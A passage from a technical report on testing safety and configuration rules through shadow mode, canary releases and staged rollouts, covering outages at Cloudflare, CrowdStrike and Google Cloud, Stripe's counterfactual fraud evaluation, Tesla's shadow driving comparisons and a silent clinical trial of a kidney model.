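Google's *Client-Transparent Migrations* points out that two systems can return identical responses and still leave different data behind. This data includes the customer's bill, the count of requests towards a usage limit and the figures on a monitoring page. For instance, two versions of a service might both answer "done" while one charges for the request twice.

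Users can notice the comparison, because Scientist runs the two versions one after the other and a slow candidate delays the response. The tool doesn't protect against a candidate so slow that the request times out. The README suggests running risky experiments on a low percentage of requests, so that a user who hits a timeout can probably avoid the experiment by refreshing the page.

### Canary and control groups

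In Google's method, engineers compare the canary with a control group that runs the old version at the same time. Comparing the service before and after a change is less reliable because traffic varies. After a Monday release, for example, they might be comparing a working day with a weekend.

The size of the canary limits how much damage a faulty release can do. The table applies the 20% failure rate and 5% canary from Google's example to a hypothetical service with a million requests an hour. It also shows the result for a 1% canary.

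| Share of traffic on the new version | Failed requests in one hour | Error rate for the whole service |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200,000 | 20% |
| 5% | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1% | 2,000 | 0.2% |

The number of failures is the total traffic multiplied by the canary's share of it, the canary's error rate and the time until someone reverses the release. Google assumes that engineers take the same time to reverse the release with or without a canary. If the service is allowed to fail 0.1% of its requests, it can have 720,000 failures in a 30-day month. An hour of the faulty release would use 28% of that allowance with full deployment and 1.4% with the 5% canary.

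A small canary is more likely to miss rare faults. If a defect affects one request in 100,000, the 5% canary will average one failure every two hours, with about a 60% chance of none in any given hour. By the rule of three, an hour without failures shows only that the error rate is probably below 6 in 100,000. A larger or longer canary gives better evidence but exposes more people to any defect. Google recommends several stages, starting with a small group to check for crashes and failed requests, then a larger one to check subtler measures. The time of day also matters, because performance faults typically appear only under heavy load.

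Engineers also need separate measurements for each group, because an overall error rate of 1% may be hard to distinguish from ordinary errors. If a canary runs for 30 minutes but they look at errors per hour, they may also blame the new version for errors that occurred before it started.

Google advises using perhaps a dozen measures at most to evaluate a canary, preferably ones that reflect problems users would notice. For a simple web service, it suggests response codes and response times. Higher processor use may not harm anyone, and tracking it can cause so many false alarms that operators start to ignore the canary.

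Google says engineers can often exclude response codes in the 400s when evaluating a canary, because a popular but broken link can produce many "404 not found" responses that have nothing to do with the release. But web services commonly refuse forbidden requests with code 403, so a canary that excluded the whole range could pass a safety policy that was blocking thousands of legitimate requests.

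### Automatic verdicts

Google automated the comparison of canary and control groups with its Canary Analysis Service, which evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018, *Canary Analysis Service*). The service doesn't alter anything in production. A separate rollout tool deploys the change to a canary group, specifies the canary and control groups, and requests an evaluation. The service needs at least five minutes of data. It then runs a set of checks, such as whether the canary crashes significantly more often than the control, and returns "pass" or "fail". The rollout tool can then continue the rollout, reverse the change or alert a person.

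One failed check fails the whole evaluation, which is a reason to use few checks. If a team runs 12 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless release has a 46% chance of failing at least one. Davidovič and Beyer report that a few key measures generally gave much better results than a large collection of them.

The designers also left out any confidence score, because each rollout tool would have needed its own rules for acting on it. They didn't want to require engineers to know statistics, so the service sets thresholds automatically by learning how each system normally behaves during releases. If a measure routinely varies by more than 1%, a check that tolerates only 1% will keep failing, and the service learns to ignore that check.

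This learning has the same weakness as the SELinux tool that turns logged denials into permissions. Davidovič and Beyer warn that if someone keeps retrying a release with a dangerous fault, the service will eventually treat the fault as normal and stop flagging it. When the service has no history to learn from, it applies its most generous standard. People could also overrule the service, and in some incidents they ignored a failed canary and released broken software.

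The evidence that the service worked is suggestive. Davidovič and Beyer write that it had probably prevented hundreds of outages serious enough for a formal review, and that groups not using it had noticeably more such reviews. But those groups may have differed in other ways, such as how careful they were or the age of their systems. The team considered ignoring some failed verdicts to measure the service's effect, but expected no clear signal because so many factors determine how bad an outage becomes. Instead, it studied major outages that the service could have prevented but did not, to decide which features to add.

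### How users and other systems react

Mirroring, like shadow mode, can't show how people respond to a change. In *Everyone knows Canary Deployments, but do you know the Dark Read pattern?*, theburningmonk makes this point about duplicated reads and adds that processing everything twice costs more. A canary can show how people respond, and it can also reveal effects on other systems. When Google changes a service's front end, the Canary Analysis Service can compare the back-end machines behind the canary with those behind the control, because the new front end may send requests that those machines handle badly.

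Users' reactions to the canary can also make its comparison with the control less reliable. In Google's example, someone sends two requests in a row. The canary answers the first, and its answer changes the second request, which goes to the control.

Applying a new safety policy to a random share of requests could produce a falsely reassuring result. Suppose the policy applies to 5% of requests and wrongly blocks one. If the user tries again, there is a 95% chance that the old policy handles the retry and allows it. The block looks like a brief inconvenience, but under full enforcement the user would be blocked every time. Assigning users to the canary instead of individual requests avoids this, provided the system can recognise returning users.

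GitHub uses both methods in sequence. According to GitHub's *How we improved availability through iterative simplification*, the company's engineers measure a proposed change with Scientist, then release it to early-access users, and then to a growing percentage of everyone else. They remove the faults that a comparison can find before the change affects any users.

The remaining faults affect real users. The example policy in the first section made 491 false blocks per million requests. Enforcing it on 5% of the traffic would wrongly block about 25 of every million total requests, and the operator could see whether those users rephrased, complained or left. For many services that is acceptable. But Google's calculation that the damage is limited counts only failed requests and explicitly excludes incidents such as data leaks, where a single request may cause serious harm.

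## Outages caused by safety and configuration rules, 2019 to 2025

Cloudflare runs a worldwide network of servers between websites and their visitors, which passes on ordinary requests and filters out attacks. By 2019, the company was releasing its software in stages, as Google and GitHub did, but it sent new firewall rules to every machine at once. On 2 July 2019, an engineer released one of these rules in "simulate" mode, the company's name for shadow mode. Although the rule could not block requests, it cut off most of the network's traffic for 27 minutes.

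Four later outages (one at CrowdStrike, one at Google Cloud and two more at Cloudflare) also began with a change to rules, data or settings that was not rolled out gradually.

### A rule that only logged

The 2019 rule was a minor change to Cloudflare's defences against cross-site scripting. Graham-Cumming explained in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (2019) that even in simulate mode, the servers have to run a rule on each request to find out whether it matches. This rule contained a pattern that used up the processor time available for web traffic.

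That pattern was a regular expression, a compact way of describing text to search for. The slow part was essentially `.*.*=.*`. Each `.*` matches any number of characters, including none, so the pattern matches any text that contains an equals sign. Because the first two `.*` are adjacent, the software can divide the text before the equals sign between them in many ways.

To match "x=x", the software first assigns the whole text to the first wildcard. That leaves no equals sign to match, so it backtracks by removing one character from the first wildcard, assigning the remainder to the second and trying again. It succeeds only when the first wildcard has the first "x" and the second has nothing. Graham-Cumming counted the steps for this text and some longer ones.

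| Text | Steps to match `.*.*=.*` |
|---|---|
| x=x | 23 |
| x=xx | 33 |
| x=xxx | 45 |
| x= followed by 20 x's | 555 |

These counts all equal n² + 7n + 15, where n is the number of x's after the equals sign. Doubling a long text therefore roughly quadruples the work, and 1,000 x's would take about a million steps. Text that doesn't match can take even more steps, because the software tries every possibility before rejecting it. Rejecting 20 x's with no equals sign takes 4,067 steps. If the pattern also requires a semicolon at the end, rejecting "x=" followed by 20 x's takes 5,353 steps.

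In 1968, Ken Thompson published a method that avoids this by following all possible matches at the same time and reading each character once, so the work grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Cloudflare's firewall used a backtracking engine with no such guarantee. Weeks earlier, engineers had also accidentally removed a protection against excessive processor use while changing the firewall to use less processor time.

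The automated tests checked that the firewall blocked attacks and let legitimate requests through, but they didn't check processor use. The tests didn't take noticeably longer to run, either. The rule passed, and at 13:42 UTC the system began sending it out. Cloudflare's distribution system typically delivered a change to every machine, in more than 180 cities, in about 2.3 seconds.

New software took hours or days to reach Cloudflare's whole network. It went first to a site used only by employees, then to a small group of non-paying customers, then to three canary sites, and finally everywhere else. Firewall rules skipped these stages by design, because attackers can often exploit a weakness soon after it becomes public. The firewall team had handled 476 rule changes in the previous 60 days, about one every three hours. Its procedure allowed any of them to go out worldwide at once, including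 the change that caused the outage, which was not an emergency.

The first alarm came three minutes after the release. Engineers first suspected an attack, but by 14:00 they had traced the fault to the firewall. They decided to turn it off worldwide but had trouble reaching the controls because Cloudflare's login service ran on the failing network. A security feature that disables rarely used accounts had also locked out some staff. They turned the firewall off at 14:07, and traffic returned to normal two minutes later. Customers had no firewall protection until 14:52, though Cloudflare's other defences kept working.

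### Resource limits for a shadow policy

*Contributors, mitigators & risks*, an outside analysis from Surfing Complexity, lists as one contributing factor that Cloudflare ran simulated rules on the same machines as enforced ones. It describes any simulation in production as itself a change that carries some risk. A shadow policy that shares a processor with live traffic can slow or stop that traffic even when the policy's decisions are not enforced.

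Cloudflare's engineers restored the lost protection and inspected all 3,868 firewall rules for similar patterns. The company also planned to measure each rule's performance during testing and to switch to an engine with guaranteed limits on running time.

Operators can also stop a shadow policy's evaluation if it is slow, because no user is waiting for the decision. Suppose a server spends 5 milliseconds of processor time on each request, and a shadow rule normally adds 0.5 milliseconds. That is 10% more work, which the operator can plan for. But if the rule takes 5 seconds on one request in a thousand, it roughly doubles the server's total work. Stopping each evaluation after 1 millisecond limits the extra work to 20%.

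The log should record these interrupted evaluations as a separate result. If the system counted them as "allow" or left them out, the flag rate would describe only requests that were quick to check. The operator also needs the count before enforcing the rule, since an enforced rule that times out must either block the request or let it through.

Running the shadow policy on separate machines with mirrored traffic protects the live service better but requires more hardware. It also makes the trial less realistic, and Surfing Complexity notes that engineers can have more confidence in a simulation the closer it is to production. Resource limits matter even more for AI classifiers, which typically need far more computation per request than matching a text pattern.

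### Four later outages

The four later outages differ in what changed and how long recovery took.

| Outage | What changed | How far it spread | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | Detection rules | Windows computers that received the new file | About 99% of installations back online by 29 July |
| Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | Policy on usage limits | All regions, within seconds | Up to three hours |
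| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | Input file for a bot classifier | The whole network, repeatedly | About three hours for most traffic |
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | Setting that turned off a test tool | The whole network, within seconds | 25 minutes |

Part of CrowdStrike's Falcon security software runs in the Windows kernel, where a fault can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike updates some of Falcon's detection rules through data files, without releasing new software. On 19 July 2024, one of these updates crashed Windows computers. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traced the crashes to a mismatch between the rules and the software that read them. The template for one family of rules had 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules in the family accepted anything in the last field, so the software never tried to read the missing value.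 The 19 July update included a rule that required a specific value there, which made the software read past the end of the list and crash Windows. Linux and macOS computers did not use the file, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*.

In its preliminary review, CrowdStrike (2024) said it sent the rules straight into production because it had tested the template in March, it trusted the program that checks new rules, and earlier rules of the same kind had worked. But the checking program assumed the software would supply 21 values, and none of the earlier rules had tested the last field. A log-only setting probably wouldn't have helped, because the crash occurred while the software was comparing values, before it decided whether to block anything. Releasing the rules to a few computers first would have limited the damage.

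After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing new rules to successively larger groups of computers. It watches each group for crashes, slow performance and sudden rises in false detections before moving to the next. Customers can also choose where and when to accept new rules. CrowdStrike reported in its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) that it had completed the added deployment stages and checks by 6 August 2024.

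Google's Service Control system checks whether each request to a Google service is authorised and within the customer's usage limit. On 29 May 2025, Google released new code for these checks region by region. The release did not expose a fault in the code because the faulty part ran only in response to a particular kind of policy change, and nobody had made one. On 12 June, a new policy with some accidentally blank fields entered the database, which copied it around the world within seconds rather than in stages. The code could not handle the blanks, and Service Control crashed in every region.

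Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reposted as *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), concludes that a feature flag would have caught the fault in staging. A feature flag is a switch that lets engineers turn on new code for one group at a time. Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes, but needed 40 minutes to apply the new code's off switch everywhere. In one of the largest regions, servers then overloaded the database by all contacting it at once as they restarted. Google (2025) put the total duration at three hours.

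Google promised to distribute such data incrementally, even when the business wants it updated everywhere at once. It also promised to put every change to critical software behind a feature flag and to let Service Control keep serving requests when one of its checks fails. Its report gives no dates for completing these changes.

Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025 began with a classifier that estimates whether a request comes from a bot. The classifier reads a list of "features", the traits it uses to judge requests, and a database query produces a new list every five minutes. After engineers changed the database's permissions, the query began returning duplicates. These pushed the list from its usual 60 or so features past 200, the most the servers' software could accept. The newer version of the software then failed and returned errors to visitors.

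The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Cloudflare (2025) wrote that customers who used the score to block bots would have seen many false positives (real visitors blocked as bots). An operator who watched only for server errors during a canary release could have missed this second failure.

Cloudflare was making the database change gradually, but each new list went to the whole network, so the gradual rollout did not limit how many people the fault affected. It also made the fault harder to diagnose. For a time, some queries reached updated parts of the database and produced a bad list, while others produced a good one. The network repeatedly failed and recovered, which made the engineers suspect an attack.

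On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was responding to a flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. React's developers had rated the flaw 10.0, the highest score on the standard severity scale (TechInformed, 2025). Cloudflare was gradually increasing the amount of each request that its firewall could inspect, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. An internal tool for testing new firewall rules did not support the larger size, so engineers turned it off through a settings system that sends changes to every server within seconds.

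The tool worked much like shadow mode: the firewall evaluated a separate set of test rules alongside the live ones. The off switch correctly skipped the test rules, but the older software then tried to read their missing results and returned an error for the whole request. The fault had gone unnoticed for years because nobody had used the switch on that kind of rule before. Cloudflare (2025) reported that the affected customers accounted for about 28% of its web traffic.

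Isolating a shadow policy means containing its errors as well as its processor use. If a shadow result is missing or faulty, the live request should continue, as it does with GitHub's Scientist library.

### What Cloudflare had repaired by 2026

After the 2019 outage, Cloudflare promised to release firewall rules in stages, except during active attacks. The changes that failed in 2025 were to a data file and a setting, and Cloudflare still released both instantly. In its repair plan, *Code Orange* (19 December 2025), the company admitted that it had not applied its staged release method to configuration changes and promised to do so in all production systems by the end of March 2026. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* described the December outage as another example of the danger of changing configuration globally.

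The repair work itself caused an outage. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new automatic task meant to delete internet address ranges that customers had asked to remove. Because of a mistake, the task's query returned all the customers' ranges, and the task began deleting them. It withdrew about 1,100, a quarter of the total, in 50 minutes. The task deleted the ranges gradually, so an engineer was able to stop it before it affected the other customers. This is some evidence for making changes gradually, but no automatic check stopped the task, and full recovery took about five hours from the first failure.

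By May 2026, Cloudflare reported it had finished the work that would have prevented both 2025 outages. A new system called Snapstone releases configuration changes gradually, monitors their effects and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong. If a server can't read a new file, it keeps using the previous one. Cloudflare said it released internal configuration changes this way "in most cases" and was still extending another safeguard, which runs separate copies of its services for different groups of customers. These are Cloudflare's own claims. In 2019, it had also said it believed its changes meant "such an outage will never recur". The November 2025 outage had a different cause, but Cloudflare called it its worst since 2019.

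### Speed against staging

The argument for instant rules is that attackers can strike before a staged release finishes. In May 2019, Cloudflare saw a huge rise in attacks on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, soon after a vulnerability was announced. It used the fast route to protect customers who had not yet patched their systems. If a rule takes a day to pass through every stage, the last customers to receive it are exposed for an extra day, and any time in shadow mode adds to that exposure.

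None of the changes behind the five outages needed to take effect everywhere within seconds. Graham-Cumming listed the worldwide release of a non-emergency rule among the causes of the 2019 outage. The bot classifier's file was a routine update, and CrowdStrike relied on earlier tests rather than claiming that its update was urgent. Google wanted its usage limits to be the same everywhere, but later decided that it should release even such data in steps. Cloudflare made the December 2025 change during a real emergency, but turning off the test tool did not protect anyone, and the company was releasing the actual protection gradually. In its repair plan, Cloudflare wrote that near-instant deployment was useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

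The companies described their outages in detail but did not count the attacks that fast rules had stopped. Fast rule changes also rarely failed. In 2019, Cloudflare's firewall team was making about eight rule changes a day, and the company had not had a global outage for six years. These reports show that a single faulty change could stop service almost everywhere, but they don't establish whether instant rules have done more harm than good.

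Staging can also be much faster than the hours or days that Cloudflare allowed for software. In the outages at Cloudflare and Google, automated tests or engineers detected a problem within about three minutes of the first failures. A ten-minute trial on 5% of traffic would probably have revealed each fault, and would have put about as much traffic at risk as a 30-second worldwide failure. It would have delayed protection by ten minutes, or left a bot classifier working from a slightly older file. A trial this short would miss faults that develop slowly and false blocks that affect few users, so ordinary rules still need longer trials.

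Ordinary rule changes should go through the same stages as code. Staging limits the damage from a bad rule, and the Google and CrowdStrike outages showed that code may work until a new rule makes it run in a way nobody has tested. A successful code release doesn't show that the code can handle rules written later, so engineers need to release the two together or stage the rule separately when it arrives.

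Surfing Complexity argues that Cloudflare can send fewer rules worldwide at once but can't stop doing so entirely. Operators also need a fast way to turn off a faulty rule. In 2019, Cloudflare's traffic recovered within two minutes of the firewall's shutdown, whereas Google's off switch took 40 minutes to reach every region. But using an off switch is also a worldwide change, and it caused Cloudflare's outage on 5 December 2025.

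Engineers rarely practise using a procedure reserved for emergencies. When Cloudflare's login system failed in 2019, few of its staff had experience with the procedure for bypassing it. In both 2025 outages, the company's security controls again kept people from the tools they needed. Cloudflare has since created backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 employees took part in a drill on 7 April 2026.

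## Models that decide in shadow: fraud, driving and medicine

Engineers hand-wrote most of the rules described so far. Payment companies, carmakers and hospitals have also used shadow mode to test models that learn patterns from past data. To evaluate a model and train its successor, developers need to know how past cases turned out. Once a model's decisions take effect, they change the outcomes that developers can record.

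Suppose a fraud model flags a card payment. What the operator can learn about the payment depends on the mode.

| Mode | What happens to the flagged payment | What the operator can observe | What the operator can't observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | It goes through | Whether the cardholder later disputes it | Whether the customer would have tried again or left after a block |
| Enforcing | The system blocks it | Whether the customer tries again or leaves | Whether the cardholder would have disputed it |

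A shadow log records what happened after the system allowed a flagged case, but not what would have happened if the system had blocked it. An enforcement log lacks the outcomes of allowing flagged cases. Running either mode for longer doesn't supply the missing outcomes, because every additional flagged case gets the same treatment.

### Missing outcomes in payment fraud

Stripe processes card payments for online businesses, and its fraud product, Radar, scores each payment for risk. When a criminal uses a stolen card, the real cardholder usually notices and disputes the charge, and the business loses the money. These disputes replace much of the human review in the first section's example. They also reveal fraud the model missed, so a shadow log of payments can be used to measure recall as well as precision.

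But disputes arrive slowly. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about Stripe's methods, Manapat said that a cardholder might take two months to notice a fraudulent charge. The developers in his example therefore use only data that is at least 60 days old. A team that ran a shadow test this week would have to wait about two months for dependable results.

After promotion, the company stops getting labels for the payments its model flags. In Manapat's example, a company trains a model on payments from January to September 2013, checks it on October's payments, and starts blocking every payment that scores above 50. A year later it repeats the procedure with new data and gets a much worse model. The first model had been blocking fraud all year, and the blocked payments had no outcomes for the new model to learn from. Fraudsters also change their tactics, but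 Manapat did not think this explained such a large drop.

In a 2015 abstract for a talk of the same name, Manapat warned that a model trained on what remains will be biased towards detecting "residual fraud", the kinds its predecessor missed. If the company then replaced the old model with the new one, fraud that the old one used to catch could get through again.

### Letting a random share through

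Stripe addressed this by letting through a small random share of the payments it would otherwise block. Manapat gave a hypothetical example of a million payments, where 900,000 score below 50 and 100,000 score above 50. In the example, Stripe allows all the low-scoring payments and a random 5% of the high-scoring ones.

| Payments | Number | Fraudulent | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low score, allowed | 900,000 | 10,000 | 890,000 |
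| High score, let through at random | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| High score, blocked | 95,000 | Unknown | Unknown |

Of the 5,000 high-scoring payments let through, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, so precision is about 80%. The company let through one in 20 high-scoring payments, so the 4,000 observed frauds imply about 80,000 among all such payments. Adding the 10,000 low-scoring frauds gives an estimated total of 90,000, and the model's recall is 80,000 divided by 90,000, or 89%.

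These figures greatly overstate how common fraud is. According to Stripe's *How we built it*, only about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, or 1,000 in a million. If 800 of those had high scores, a 5% pass-through would reveal about 40, and chance alone could easily put the estimate of high-scoring frauds anywhere between about 560 and 1,040. With Manapat's 80,000 high-scoring frauds, the margin would be only about 3% either way.

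The company pays for this information by allowing fraud that it could have stopped. To learn more from the same losses, it can let through many payments just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few with the highest scores. Manapat imagined a risk team giving the developers a budget of $10,000 a month for fraud that they deliberately let through. Such a budget makes sense when someone can put a price on each mistake and refund the victim, but it would be hard to justify for a safety policy meant to prevent injuries.

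Randomising each payment separately causes another problem, because a fraudster whose card fails will often try it again. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being allowed, someone who tries ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one payment through. The calculation also requires independent evidence, and ten attempts by the same person aren't independent. Manapat advised making one random choice for the whole payment session, then allowing or blocking everything in it. Canary releases have a similar problem when operators randomly assign each request, rather than each user, to a version.

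### Estimating the effect of a different rule

Manapat's calculation is a simple case of off-policy evaluation, a way to estimate how one decision rule (a "policy" in machine learning) would perform using data collected under another. He adapted it from work at Microsoft and Facebook on advertising, where a company can observe clicks only on the advertisements it showed.

The basic formula is the inverse-propensity estimator:

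```
V = (1/n) × Σ [ e(aᵢ | xᵢ) / b(aᵢ | xᵢ) ] × rᵢ
```

- V is the estimated average result under the new rule.
- n is the number of logged cases, and Σ means adding up the terms for all of them.
- xᵢ is what the system knew about case i when it acted, such as the payment's score.
- aᵢ is the action it took, here "allow" or "block".
- rᵢ is the result, here 1 for a fraudulent loss and 0 otherwise.
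- b(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability, or "propensity", with which the rule in force took that action in that situation.
- e(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the new rule would take the same action.

If the new rule is "allow everything", V estimates the fraud rate without any blocking. In that case, e is 1 for "allow" and 0 for "block". The low-scoring payments were certain to go through, so b is 1 and each counts once. For the high-scoring payments that the company let through, b is 0.05, so each counts 1/0.05 = 20 times. The blocked payments have a weight of zero because the new rule would never block them. The total is 10,000 × 1 + 4,000 × 20 = 90,000. Dividing by the million payments gives V = 0.09, or 9%.

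A company can use the same log to compare many thresholds without running a separate A/B test for each. Manapat's smaller example has four payments with known outcomes.

| Score | Chance of going through | Weight | Fraudulent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 1 | No |
| 45 | 100% | 1 | Yes |
| Between 50 and 62 | 25% | 4 | No |
| 65 | 20% | 5 | Yes |

If the company blocks payments that score above 50, it blocks a total weight of 9, of which 5 is fraudulent, so precision is 56%. Recall is 5 out of 6, or 83%. Lowering the threshold to 40 raises recall to 100% and precision to 60%. Raising it to 62 gives 100% precision and leaves recall at 83%. A real decision would need far more than four payments, but the method would be the same.

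The estimator works only if the rule in force had some chance of taking any action that the new rule might take in the same situation. Otherwise b is zero and the log contains no examples to reweight. Shadow mode breaks this overlap condition for every case that the new policy would block, since the probability of a block is zero. Enforcement without any pass-through breaks it for a looser rule, which would allow cases that the current one always blocks.

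The lack of overlap matters less when the operator already knows what a block does. A blocked payment can't be disputed, so Stripe can work out how much fraud a threshold of 40 would stop, even though it has never blocked payments scoring between 40 and 50. But the log doesn't show how those customers would react, so Stripe would have to block some of their payments to find out how many would give up and shop elsewhere.

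Even with overlap, the estimate is unstable when some payments have a very small chance of being let through. If a company lets through one in 10,000 of the payments with the highest scores, each one counts as 10,000 payments in the estimate. Stripe plotted its estimated precision and recall over a moving window of 90 days, and the lines jumped whenever one of these payments entered or left the window.

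### Why long sequences defeat the method

The payment example has one decision per case. A driver or an AI agent makes a series of decisions, and each one changes the situation in which the next arises. To evaluate a new rule over a whole trajectory, the estimator has to multiply the ratios from every step. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) gives the weight as follows, where H is the number of steps:

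```
weight = [e(a₁ | s₁) / b(a₁ | s₁)] × ... × [e(a_H | s_H) / b(a_H | s_H)]
```

Here s₁ is the situation at the first step and a₁ is the action taken there.

If the current rule picks one of two actions at random at each step, and the new rule would always pick the first, each matching step has a ratio of 1/0.5 = 2. Over 20 steps, only about one trajectory in a million matches the new rule at every step. That trajectory gets a weight of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, and all the others get a weight of zero. With 100,000 logged trajectories, there is a 91% chance that none match, and the estimate would then be zero however good or bad the new rule was.

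Refinements don't reliably remove the problem. One refinement weights each result only by the decisions that came before it, but *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the method's squared error can still grow as fast as 2 to the power H. A weighted version accepts some bias in return for more stable estimates, but reducing its error by even a constant factor can take a number of trajectories that grows at the same rate.

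These results describe bad cases. In *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) found that neither step-by-step weighting nor a method based on how often each situation occurs is guaranteed to reduce variance over a fixed number of steps. But they also identified conditions under which the variance of these methods grows much more slowly than the basic estimator's.

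The problem is milder when two rules nearly always agree, because the ratio is 1 at each step where they agree. With a ratio of 1.1 at each of 20 steps, the weight is only about 7. Safety policies usually flag few actions, so most steps in a trajectory would not affect its weight, but even a few flagged steps would change it a lot. If a system let each flagged action through with an independent 5% chance, a trajectory with three of them would get through intact once in 8,000 times.

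Making one random choice for the whole trajectory, as Manapat advised for payment sessions, keeps the weight at 20. The operator can then compare full enforcement with no enforcement, but learns little about rules in between, such as one that blocks only the third action.

### Cars that compare themselves with their drivers

Driving involves long sequences of decisions, and engineers have no value for b because a driver doesn't choose actions with known probabilities, such as braking at random 5% of the time. Carmakers have instead compared what their software would have done with what the driver did.

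Tesla described a narrow use of this method in September 2016. It wanted cars to brake for obstacles that their radar detected, but harmless metal can look like a threat on radar. Fortune (2016) gave the example of a soda can, whose bottom may look like a large and dangerous object. Overhead signs and bridges were also a problem, because the system couldn't determine early enough whether the car would pass underneath.

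Tech Insider's *Upgrading Autopilot* reproduces Tesla's plan for cars to "silently compare" what the driver did with when they would have braked, and upload the result. If several cars drove safely past an object, Tesla would add it to a list of harmless objects at known locations. Once the data showed that false braking would be rare, the cars would begin to brake mildly.

Shadow mode is well suited to finding false alarms. If the software would have braked for a bridge, but the driver passes under it without braking and nothing happens, the software's decision was almost certainly a false alarm. The reverse case, where the driver brakes and the software would not have, is harder to judge because engineers can't tell from the log whether the car would have crashed.

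In October 2016, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company would build self-driving hardware into every new car and run the software in shadow mode, recording when it might have avoided or caused an accident. *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars* (Chapman, 2016) reported that Musk hoped to give regulators a statistically significant amount of data showing that the software would prevent crashes and save lives. Teslarati's *Tesla pits human vs. computer while cars operate in ‘Shadow Mode’* noted that experts thought such proof would take billions of miles. Tesla had about 220 million miles of data from cars with its earlier Autopilot system.

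In a letter to California's motor vehicle department about its testing in 2017, Tesla wrote that hundreds of thousands of customers' cars were testing features in shadow mode and that it could draw on "billions of miles of real-world driving data", according to long excerpts in Automotive Testing Technology International. Tesla had not tested any car in autonomous mode on California's public roads that year. The excerpts don't give the number of crashes the software would have avoided or caused.

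More miles would not have settled the question, because the human driver keeps the car on a sensible course throughout a shadow test. Suppose the software would steer 10 centimetres too far left every second. In shadow mode, each second starts from the human driver's position, so the log records only separate 10-centimetre differences. With the software in control, the car could be a metre off course after ten seconds unless the software corrected itself. Other drivers would also have reacted to the car's different movements, but the log contains only their reactions to the human's driving.

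Engineers at Chinese car and self-driving companies raised other objections in interviews with Su, who writes for the trade publication 42HOW. Shadow mode commonly flags differences between the software and the driver for investigation. This treats the driver as correct, though drivers make mistakes and good drivers make different choices. A driver who coasts to save fuel may trigger a report even if the software's choice was equally safe.

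Su also described how hard it is to find the cause of a disagreement. If the software would have braked sharply, it may have detected an obstacle that wasn't there or wrongly predicted that another road user would cut in, and engineers have to trace each case by hand. The comparison can also miss faults. If the software briefly fails to detect an object but a later stage smooths over the gap, its planned course still matches the driver's and the car reports nothing. Su's account is based on interviews and gives no error rates, but any system that compares only final driving decisions will have these limitations.

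Tesla's version depended less on the driver than that description suggests. By 2021, according to Su, Tesla had developed 221 triggers for sending data, and some compared parts of the car's own system, for example to catch an object that the radar detected but the camera missed. IEEE Spectrum's *The Radical Scope of Tesla’s Data Hoard* reported that Tesla's engineers could choose the conditions under which a car records and uploads a "snapshot". Such triggers are a good way to collect unusual situations for training. To estimate how often the software errs, engineers would also need a random sample of the driving that triggered nothing.

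Tesla's recent case to regulators relies on data from cars that its software was driving. *Article 39*, its submission for European approval of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), reports nearly 2 billion miles with the system in 2025. Major collisions were 40% to 69% less frequent, depending on road type, than in Teslas driven manually with active safety features. The system requires an attentive driver who can take over, so these figures measure the software and the driver together.

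Tesla concedes that the comparison does not prove the software caused the difference. Drivers choose when to turn the system on, and the company did not adjust for traffic, weather or time of day. Suppose every car has one crash per million miles in dry weather and three in rain, whether the software or a person is driving. If 90% of the system's miles are dry but only 60% of manual miles are, the system will have 1.2 crashes per million miles against 1.8 for manual driving, and will appear 33% safer even though it prevented no crashes.

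The submission also includes more than 793,000 miles of testing by Tesla's engineers in eight European countries, with no collisions "due to FSD (Supervised) performance". By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a rate as high as about one such collision every 264,000 miles. Tesla's wording would exclude any collision that the company attributed to another cause.

Outsiders have had difficulty checking Tesla's safety claims. Fortune (2025) reported that the company was asking federal regulators to keep the safety record of its robotaxis confidential. In 2026, a letter published by Senator Markey's office questioned statements by Tesla's leaders that a car using Full Self-Driving was ten times safer than one with a human driver. According to the Miami Herald, critics objected that Tesla had counted only airbag-deployment crashes for its own cars but compared them with a US rate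 that included much milder crashes. These disputes show why regulators would want the underlying counts before accepting a company's summary of how a system performs, in use or in shadow mode. They concern only the system in use, so they leave open whether the older shadow comparisons were accurate.

### Silent trials in medicine

Hospitals run a clinical model on real patients as they arrive and hide its predictions from the staff who treat them. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) list several names for this, including "silent trial" and "shadow evaluation". Researchers later compare the predictions with what happened to the patients.

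In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe a trial in which the live results were drastically worse than the earlier ones. Their model uses ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor urine drainage. Many cases resolve without treatment, but some infants have an obstruction that requires surgery. Doctors may monitor infants with the condition for years, using repeated scans and sometimes tests that involve needles, catheters and radiation. The researchers hoped to identify sooner which infants needed surgery and spare the others the invasive tests.

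They developed the model on 1,643 kidney records from 294 patients and tested it on a random fifth of them, where its AUROC was 0.90. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen obstructed kidney higher than a randomly chosen unobstructed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran the model on new patients while the clinical team treated them as usual. On these 523 records, its AUROC was 0.50, and at the chosen threshold it flagged every kidney as obstructed.

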